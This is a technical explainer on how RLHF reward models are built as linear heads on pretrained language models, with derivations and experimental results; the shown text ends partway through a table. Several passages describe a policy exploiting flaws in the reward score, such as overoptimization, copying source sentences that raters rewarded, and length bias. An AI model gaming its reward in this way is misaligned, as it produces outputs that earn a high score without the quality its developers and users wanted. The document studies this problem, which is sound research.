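# Reward models as learned heads on pretrained language models: what comes from the labels and what from pretraining

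## What a reward model is and how it came to be built on a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where a good answer is easy to recognize but hard to define. For example, nobody can write down a formula for a faithful summary, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. The reward model is a neural network that gives a prompt and an answer a single score, and it is trained to give higher scores to the answers people pick.

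To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a language model already trained to predict billions of words, replace its last layer with a very small new one, and then train on people's choices between answers. If the reward model scores a polite and accurate answer above a rude and mistaken one, it may have learned the difference from those choices, or the language model may already have represented politeness and accuracy. Where it learned the difference affects what to expect on prompts that no rater saw.

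### People compare, a model predicts, a policy trains

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Before RLHF proper, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then followed in three steps.

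First, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. Second, the researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels. Third, the language model, called the policy in this role, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

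During that last step, the reward model scores the answers instead of a person, so the policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the score. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy drifted from the model it had started as. The penalty limits overoptimization, which means continuing to raise the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

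### One layer comes off, another goes on

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at a given position after the last layer is called the hidden state, and it represents the text up to that position. Only the hidden state at the last token can therefore reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer.

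To write text, the model needs one more operation. The unembedding matrix turns the D numbers of the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. Everything below that matrix is the backbone. To make a reward model, developers discard the unembedding matrix and attach a reward head, a linear layer from the same D numbers to a single one:

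r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h(x, y) the hidden state at the last token, w a list of D weights and b a constant. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a GPT-2 model with hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its unembedding matrix therefore has about 64 million weights, while the head that replaces it has 1,280 and perhaps a constant.

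The change takes very little code. In an example from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one line creates the head and a few more select the hidden state of the last real token. The data and the loss make the network a reward model. Its structure is not specific to preferences and could also be used for a spam filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that developers have long built text classifiers the same way on BERT, an older family of language models.

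One could also apply the head at every token to get a running score of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe uses only the score of the finished answer, both in training and afterwards.

### Why only differences between scores count

A preference label records a winner and gives neither answer a score, so training has to find scores under which the recorded winners were likely to win. The usual link between the two is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, a positive number, and that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ lets the score r be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

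P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The Bradley–Terry loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives the chosen answer a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Statistically, the procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

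Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The constant b in the head therefore cancels, and researchers have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

The loss would also permit a different shift in scores for every prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. An answer about cooking that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax law that scores 1. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, considered this problem but found more regularity across prompts than the loss requires. They collected 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the scores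 that a reward model gave each set of answers. They then used a linear predictor to estimate the average from the prompt alone. For one of their three reward models, the predictor accounted for between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the answers.

The loss does not require this regularity. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that it arises because reward models are fine-tuned language models, trained on many prompts with only a few answers each, and may generalize best by using one scale for all prompts. They also mention a more mundane possibility, that some kinds of answer, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt. They call both explanations speculative, and they had no reward model without pretraining for comparison. Still, the case shows that the labels and the loss can leave a property of the scores undetermined,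 so the pretrained network could influence it.

### Reward networks without pretraining

RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games, not language, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward network learned to predict their picks through the Bradley–Terry model, where a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments.

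These networks were small. For the robots, the reward network had two layers of 64 units and read the robot's observations and actions. For the games, it had four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. The paper mentions no weights from earlier training on other data. In the games section, "pretrain" refers to an early round of fitting to comparisons. Training adjusted every weight, and only the comparisons provided information about what was good.

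The robots needed few labels. With 700, they did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took a person less than an hour to provide, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Training on the games used 5,500 labels, and the results were mixed. In Q*bert, the player never learned to beat the first level from human labels.

The true rewards in the robot tasks were simple functions of positions, distances and velocities, and the network received much the same quantities as input, so it had little left to learn. 700 labels may not be enough to teach a network other things people care about. The labels were also the reward network's only source of information about the goal, so it had no guidance in situations they did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, and none from the player's later behavior, the Pong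 player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The move to pretrained language models

Summaries pose a different problem, because whether a summary is faithful depends on the meaning of two texts, which is hard to compute from the tokens. Ziegler and colleagues changed the design and built their reward model from a language model, "Since the reward model needs to understand language". They added a randomly initialized linear head to the final hidden state of the 774-million-weight GPT-2 and fine-tuned the large network for reward modeling as well as for writing. Raters chose the best of four texts, so the loss extended Bradley–Terry from two options to four.

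Ziegler and colleagues tried two kinds of task, which needed different numbers of labels. For continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough. Raters preferred the trained policy's continuations to the untrained policy's for 88% of story excerpts in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one, and increasing the number of labels to 20,000 brought no clear gain. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a possible link, which they did not test, to earlier work in which a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. If the link holds, the network already had something close to a feature for cheerfulness, and the labels were needed only to identify it.

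Summarization took up to 60,000 labels and went less smoothly. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters liked the copied sentences, which are quick to check against the source and usually true. The labels clearly shaped this result, since the researchers had wanted proper summaries and got what their raters rewarded. The policy also skipped greetings and other preamble before it started copying. GPT-2 already did this before any preference training, so it is not clear evidence of what the reward model had learned. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they could not show their reward model to be smart about anything beyond copying.

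They also tried, without success, to make one network serve as both policy and reward model. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward and 2 million practice answers for the policy, and they could not keep a shared network good at both tasks without repeating the labels until it overfitted. So they started the two from the same weights but trained them as separate networks, and later projects did the same.

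Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, repeated the summarization work with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. Their reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, each started from a model already fine-tuned with supervision on Reddit summaries. They added a randomly initialized linear head, with 2,048 weights in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger, and trained the model in one pass over 64,832 comparisons. They trained between three and ten copies with different random seeds and kept the best, because they found that the head's initialization and the order of the data both affected the result.

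A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, so all the choices together would fit into about eight kilobytes. The summaries themselves contain far more text, but the loss only trains the network to tell the chosen one from the rejected one. The backbone had already been trained on between 200 and 300 billion tokens. Eight kilobytes is far too little to learn English from, so it's safe to say that the reward model's ability to read came from earlier training. But it is enough to select which of the properties the network already represents get rewarded, and also to add a crude new habit that the raters' choices happen to favor.

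Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, by about 1.1%. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. The gain from size may come from pretraining, from the additional weights that the labels can adjust, or from both. This experiment cannot separate the two effects.

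InstructGPT extended the recipe from summaries to many kinds of requests. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,207 training prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all pairs from the same prompt together. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the policy with 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable and took much more compute. According to the main text, the reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned model with its unembedding layer removed. According to an appendix, the final one started from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks. Either way, the backbone had been trained on more than raw internet text before the first preference label, and "pretraining" in discussions of reward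 models often includes this intermediate training.

In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. Ranking accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training and 69.6% for the others; chance is 50%. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so accuracy could not have risen much further.

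### The head is small, the trained part is not

Describing a reward model as "a linear layer on top of a language model" suggests that the language model supplies the concepts and a few thousand new weights determine which of them count as good. This description fits when developers freeze the backbone, leaving the pretrained network unchanged and training only the head. The labels then affect only the weights in w, so the score can respond only to properties already present in the hidden state.

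The usual practice is full fine-tuning, which changes the backbone together with the head. In the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues, the head made up roughly one weight in 1.6 million. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports training both the pretrained weights and the final linear layer, on backbones that included a 35-billion-weight model from Cohere. Its training runs lasted 155 steps of 32 examples, or just under 5,000 examples, because longer training led to overfitting. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also trained the backbone and head together.

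A reward model with a frozen backbone has the same architecture as one that is fully fine-tuned, which may be why people confuse the two, but they support different conclusions. If a reward model with a frozen backbone tracks honesty, then the backbone already represented honesty, or something correlated with it, in a form that a linear layer could read. If a fully fine-tuned model tracks honesty, training on the labels may have created that feature, strengthened it, or only taught the head to read it. This training typically uses a small learning rate and a single pass over the data, which gives some reason to think that the backbone does not change very much, but one has to measure how much it changes.

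The labels have also changed since InstructGPT, and some now come from language models rather than people. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and trained 120 of them for comparison. It describes starting the first reward model from a supervised fine-tuned model as standard practice. In one of its two main training sets, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged all 270,000 preferences. Such labels partly reflect what GPT-4o learned in its own pretraining, so the contrast between human choices and pretrained concepts is less clear than it was in 2020.

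### Scalar heads, written judgments and automatic checks in 2026

Papers from 2026 still present the linear head with Bradley–Terry loss as the standard design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a range of backbones from 350 million to 70 billion weights and reports that larger ones usually generalize better. The design's main advantage is that scoring takes little computation, because the network reads the answer once and outputs a number. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs very many scores, as well as choosing the best of several sampled answers and comparing models. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used such scores to decide which of several language models should handle a given prompt.

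Some variants keep the head and change the labels. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from whether a final answer was correct and predict correctness at every token, and process reward models, which learn from judgments of each step in a chain of reasoning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the head and trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. One can then compute a score from the probabilities that the trained language model gives to an answer, which makes it an implicit reward model rather than an explicit one with a head.

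The main alternative to the scalar head is the generative reward model, which keeps its unembedding matrix and writes a judgment that ends in a verdict or a grade. In the simplest version, developers prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, which requires no preference training for the task. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, attributes the growing popularity of generative reward models to their use of large language models' reasoning abilities and to the more detailed feedback they give.

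It is less clear whether generative models judge better. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks, but that remark rests on work from 2024 and early 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Its generative model, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 27 billion weights and was competitive with a public reward model of 340 billion. With voting over 32 of its judgments, it also matched a generative reward model of 671 billion weights.

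These gains require more computation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains a generative reward model by reinforcement learning, with eight sampled judgments per prompt and up to 12,000 tokens per judgment, and then uses it as the reward for training a policy. A scalar head would have needed only one pass over each answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes combining scalar and generative reward models for efficiency. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers the now substantial work on rewards that depend on how an answer fares against an explicit list of written criteria.

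For some tasks, developers need neither kind of judge because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and a compiler or a set of tests can check code. Wu cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, whose training relied on fixed rules for the accuracy and format of its answers. Such a reward uses no preference labels or pretrained network, so the question of what each contributes doesn't apply. It is also typically tied to one task, and developers can't write a rule of this kind to check whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

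## The mathematics of a reward head: what one preference label changes

When the backbone is frozen, a few lines of algebra show exactly how one preference label changes the score of every other answer, including answers to prompts that no rater saw. Noam Razin and colleagues derived this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and then tested how far it holds when they trained the whole network.

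### One label, one step

Let h₊ be the hidden state for a prompt followed by the chosen answer, and h₋ the hidden state for the same prompt followed by the rejected one. The constant b cancels, so the Bradley–Terry loss for this label is

loss = −log σ(w · (h₊ − h₋))

Training by gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so one step changes the head to

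w_new = w + η g (h₊ − h₋), with g = σ(r₋ − r₊)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers before the step. The factor g is the probability the model assigned to the rater preferring the rejected answer. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.12 when the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, so a label that the model already predicts well hardly changes the head.

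Now take any other answer, to the same prompt or a different one, with hidden state h′. Its score is w · h′, so the step changes it by

change in score = η g h′ · (h₊ − h₋)

The inner product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when h′ has a larger inner product with h₊ than with h₋, and zero when h′ is perpendicular to h₊ − h₋. The formula is exact because the score is linear in w.

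In this formula, the other answer's words affect its score change only through its hidden state. If two answers have the same hidden state, their scores change by the same amount, even if they have no words in common.

The label contributes very little to the step beyond setting which way the scores move. If the rater had picked the other answer, h₊ and h₋ would trade places and the head would move the opposite way along the same line. That line depends on the two texts and the backbone, so the geometry left by pretraining determines which other answers' scores also move and how far.

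A ranking depends only on the gaps between scores. One label changes the score gap between two unseen answers, with hidden states h′₁ and h′₂, by η g (h′₁ − h′₂) · (h₊ − h₋). The label therefore carries over to another pair to the extent that its hidden states differ in the same direction as those of the labeled pair.

After many steps, the head equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the differences h₊ − h₋ from the training pairs. If politeness has its own direction in the hidden states and no training pair differs along it, the head's weight on politeness stays at its starting value, which is usually random.

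### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates. The first measures how well the text answers the question, and the second its length. The head starts at (0, 0) and η is 0.1. All scores are zero at first, so g is 0.5 and ηg is 0.05.

A rater compares a relevant, long answer at (1, 0.9) with a less relevant, short one at (0.6, 0.1) and chooses the first. The difference is (0.4, 0.8), and the head becomes (0.02, 0.04). The rater may have cared only about relevance, but length gets twice the weight because the two answers differed twice as much in length. A long, irrelevant answer at (0, 1) now scores 0.04, higher than the 0.02 for a short, relevant one at (1, 0).

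In a second pair, the rater chooses (1, 0.1) over (0.2, 0.5). The current head gives both answers a score of 0.024, so g is again 0.5. The difference between the answers is (0.8, −0.4), and the update moves the head to (0.06, 0.02). The first weight, which was smaller than the second, is now larger.

| | Head | Short correct answer (1, 0) | Long irrelevant answer (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
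| After the first label | (0.02, 0.04) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After the second label | (0.06, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The second label helped because the more relevant answer in that pair was not the longer one. A thousand more pairs like the first would have kept the weight on length larger than the weight on relevance. Length bias is a known problem in real reward models too.

A different backbone can also reverse the order, without a second label. Suppose pretraining had represented length at half the scale, so that the first pair were at (1, 0.45) and (0.6, 0.05). The same label on the same two texts would give the head (0.02, 0.02). The long irrelevant answer, now at (0, 0.5), would score 0.01, below the short correct one at 0.02. Halving the scale of a coordinate cuts its influence to a quarter, because the coordinate enters once when the head learns and again when it scores. A property the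 backbone represents strongly therefore starts with much more influence than one it represents faintly, whatever the raters had in mind.

### Scoring without a head

The score of an implicit reward model, which has no reward head, is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it gave before training, and β is a fixed positive number. An answer scores high if training made it more likely. Such models remain in use. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), one attraction is that the score can be split up token by token, which yields rewards for single steps of an answer from labels on whole answers.

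Explicit and implicit reward models can share a starting network, data and loss. Comparing them then shows how much depends on how the score is read out of the network.

Razin and colleagues repeated the derivation for an implicit model with frozen hidden states, in which training changes only the unembedding matrix. The change in an unseen answer's score is then a sum over pairs of positions, one in the unseen answer and one in a training answer. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states at the two positions, as before, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens there. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same, and likely to be negative if they differ but each would fit well in the other's place.

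A label in favor of one answer can lower the score of another that means the same, because the probabilities of the next token must add up to one. If a label makes "sure" more likely after "the answer is", then "certainly" becomes less likely.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved this contrast under strong assumptions. They assume that the hidden states are frozen and that the learning rate is below a certain limit. Every training and test answer is a single token, and no test answer appears in training. Both kinds of reward model can rank every training pair correctly. For the explicit model, this means that some head w gives the chosen answer the higher score in every pair.

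Both models then fit the training pairs perfectly in the long run. On the test pairs, the implicit model's ranking accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however well organized the hidden states are. This is because each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and training changes only the rows of tokens that occur as training answers. Two unseen tokens keep their old rows, so their scores stay tied, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

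Gradient descent turns the explicit model's reward head toward the direction of the max-margin separator, which is the head with the smallest weights among all those that score the chosen answer at least one point higher in every training pair. After enough steps, the model correctly ranks at least every test pair that the separator ranks correctly. That could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on the hidden states, about which the theorem guarantees nothing.

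The assumption that some head fits every label holds whenever no training difference is a linear combination of the others. This is plausible for up to a few thousand labels, since hidden states have a few thousand coordinates. The assumption is much less plausible for InstructGPT, which used at least 200,000 pairs from raters who often disagreed.

### Paraphrases

The theorem covers answers of one token, so Razin and colleagues also tested short sentences, this time training every weight. They used 120 prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". The chosen answer was always one that agreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 of the prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They then tested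 the reward models on new wordings of the answers, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

Both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly with the original wordings, even for the 40 prompts held back from training. With the new wordings, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit models fell to about 2%. That is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the preference for almost every paraphrase. The theorem alone would suggest a fall to only 50%, and the negative coefficients for interchangeable tokens can account for the rest.

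Razin and colleagues also computed the max-margin separator from the training pairs, using the language models' hidden states from before any reward-model training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. So the models already represented agreement in a way that held across wordings, and training on the labels only had to find that representation. However, agreement with a statement is an easy case, and these answers were only a few words long.

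### Translations, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains chat answers with preference labels from GPT-4. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

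They used seven test sets of 200 pairs each. Three were versions of the UltraFeedback test set rewritten by GPT-4.1, which paraphrased the answers in one with as little overlap in wording as possible and translated them into French and Spanish in the other two. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the meaning. The remaining sets included the mathematics and code parts of the original RewardBench. The table gives ranking accuracy, averaged over the six language models and three random seeds.

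| Test set | Chat labels, explicit | Chat labels, implicit | Math labels, explicit | Math labels, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
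| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

With chat labels, the explicit models did better on all four versions of the chat test. Their scores still fell by 6.5 points when the text was paraphrased and by almost 11 when it was translated into French, although the meaning had hardly changed. The head must therefore have put some weight on wording and language, which the hidden states carried along with meaning. Each test set had only 200 pairs, so a lead of two or three points, such as the one in French, is weak evidence of a real difference.

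In new subject areas, the explicit models lost their advantage. After training on chat, they were close to chance on the mathematics part of RewardBench, where the implicit models reached 73.7%. The implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but the results show that a head on the hidden state does not always make better use of what the network already knows.

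Explicit reward models trained on mathematics labels were nearly perfect at judging mathematical correctness but no better than a coin flip on chat. If the backbones had a single strong direction for good answers in general, we would expect training on mathematics labels to find it. Either no such direction existed in these networks, or training on 1,000 labels about correct solutions picked out something narrower.

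### Other explanations for the gap

Some researchers had suspected that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are much harder to write than to check. The solver must find a route through a network of ten points that visits each point once and returns to the start. An implicit model with 1 billion weights told valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. It could not produce a single valid route, so learning to judge routes evidently did not require learning to write them.

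In the chat experiment, the explicit model kept its advantage when they averaged the hidden states over the whole answer instead of using only the last one, and when they dropped π_ref from the implicit score. In another variant, they gave the language model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This variant has no reward head, but it held up under paraphrase and translation about as well as the explicit models. The advantage seems to come from computing the score from a representation of the finished answer rather than from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

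Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found partly similar results in an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings, the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

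The gap also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO on a model with 2 billion weights. The resulting policy won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the labels came from the explicit model and 11.1% when they came from the implicit one.

Unlike Razin and colleagues, they found that the explicit model was also better after a change of subject, from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. That is a much smaller change than from chat to mathematics. They did not test code or reasoning, where the implicit models later did so well, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

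### When the backbone moves too

The algebra so far lets only the head change, while the experiments changed everything. In full fine-tuning, the score w · h′ changes because w changes and also because h′ does. If the steps are small, the chain rule gives

change in score ≈ η g [ h′ · (h₊ − h₋) + w · (K₊ − K₋) w ]

The matrix K₊ measures how similarly the hidden states of the unseen answer (h′) and the chosen answer (h₊) respond to small changes in the backbone's weights. K₋ does the same for the unseen and rejected answers. If h′ and h₊ respond alike, a step that raises the chosen answer's score also raises the unseen answer's score.

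Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) analyzed classifiers in the same way in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*. They split each movement of a hidden state into a matrix like K, a direction set by the head, and the size of the prediction error, which plays the role of g here. From this they derived a loose upper bound on the average movement of the hidden states, equal to a constant times the error at the start of fine-tuning. They note that their analysis offers no theoretical guarantee.

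The backbone term is harder to draw conclusions from than the head term. It depends on the response of every layer, so the rewards of two answers with identical hidden states can change by different amounts. It also depends on the head. If the head starts at zero, the backbone term is zero and the backbone does not change on the first step. If the head starts with random weights, the backbone first changes in a random direction. Ren and colleagues found that with an untrained head, this direction changed a great deal early in fine-tuning.

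Fine-tuning the backbone can make a network less accurate on inputs unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks of two linear layers. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly. If the pretrained features were good and the new inputs are different enough, the fine-tuned network does worse on them than a head trained on a frozen backbone. The paper proposes training the head first and then the whole network, so that the backbone has less error left to correct. Its experiments used image classifiers, and nothing in the proof is specific to preferences.

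Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the backbone adds terms to their formula, and that these terms are hard to interpret because they depend on the architecture. They argue that the terms do not cancel the effects they identified, since their fully trained models behaved as the frozen-backbone theory predicts. This argument is reasonable, but the terms were probably not small.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the fit came from changes to the backbone rather than the head. Training on the chat data took about 310 steps with a learning rate of one millionth. The optimizer, Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each head weight could move by about 0.0003 in total. Yet the average training loss fell below 0.04, which requires a gap of about 3 points between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. With hidden states of 2,048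 numbers, the head's movement could produce that gap only if the two hidden states differed by about 5 in every coordinate, and each difference had the same sign as the change in the matching weight.

If so, the good results on paraphrases come largely from the part of the formula that the theory leaves out. Pretraining still strongly influences that part, because at the first step K₊ and K₋ depend only on the pretrained weights and the texts. Ren and colleagues note that researchers often assume that such matrices change slowly during fine-tuning. To the extent that they do, a label still spreads along similarities that pretraining created, but these are similarities across the whole network and not only in the last hidden state.

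### How many labels a head needs

Statistics gives a rough idea of how many labels it takes to find the right head. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is a linear function of them, and that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With n labels and hidden states of D numbers, the fitted head then satisfies

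error ≤ C √((D + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the typical difference between the fitted and the true score gaps on the training pairs (the root mean square, to be exact). The factor C does not depend on n, but it grows very quickly with the largest score that the model allows. Four times as many labels halve the bound. For D = 4,096, the square root is about 0.64 with 10,000 labels and 0.20 with 100,000.

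This suggests that the number of labels should be well above the number of coordinates. But the paraphrase test needed only 80 prompts to find agreement among more than a thousand coordinates. Both results can hold because the bound has to cover true rewards that point in any direction, while the relevant difference in the test was apparently one of the most prominent in the hidden states. Pretraining therefore reduced the number of labels needed.

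The bound applies only to a frozen backbone. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that InstructGPT trained the features too, and that they kept them fixed to simplify the analysis. The bound also limits the error only on pairs like those in the data, while training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it gets. The shortfall of a cautious version, which lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly, shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows. They see the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues put on policy drift as a practical form of the same caution.

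Each preference label carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 labels carry at most 100,000 bits. For a head of 4,096 weights, that is about 24 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits developers commonly use to store one. If a quarter of the labels are random errors, the useful information drops to about 19,000 bits, or between 4 and 5 per weight, which is still enough to set each weight roughly. For a backbone of 7 billion weights, even the full 100,000 bits amount to only one bit for every 70,000 weights.

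A single label can change all 7 billion weights, including those in the backbone, because the training step also depends on the two texts and on the network itself. But with the texts, their order and the random seed fixed, the labels can only select one of the outcomes that the network and the texts make possible. Selecting one of a million existing features takes only about 20 bits, but learning a simple new behavior can take just as few, so we can't tell from the number of bits alone which of the two happened in a given reward model.

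## Frozen and fine-tuned backbones compared

Freezing the backbone removes part of this uncertainty. If only the head is trained, it can use only information that was already in the hidden states before training on preference labels. Comparing this reward model with a second one, trained on the same labels but with the backbone also fine-tuned, shows how much changing the backbone adds to ranking accuracy. For a fair comparison, both reward models must start from the same network. To isolate the effect of pretraining, that network must also not have been trained on instructions or preferences, and very few of the experiments below meet this second condition.

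### One backbone, two ways of training

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared the two using Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and labels from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of answer pairs. For the frozen version, they trained only a small nonlinear head. For the tuned version, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning but still changes the hidden states.

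The table gives the ranking accuracy of both on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two sets with other kinds of prompts and answers. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chat answers.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
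| 8,000 | Tuned with LoRA | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Tuned with LoRA | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Tuned with LoRA | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

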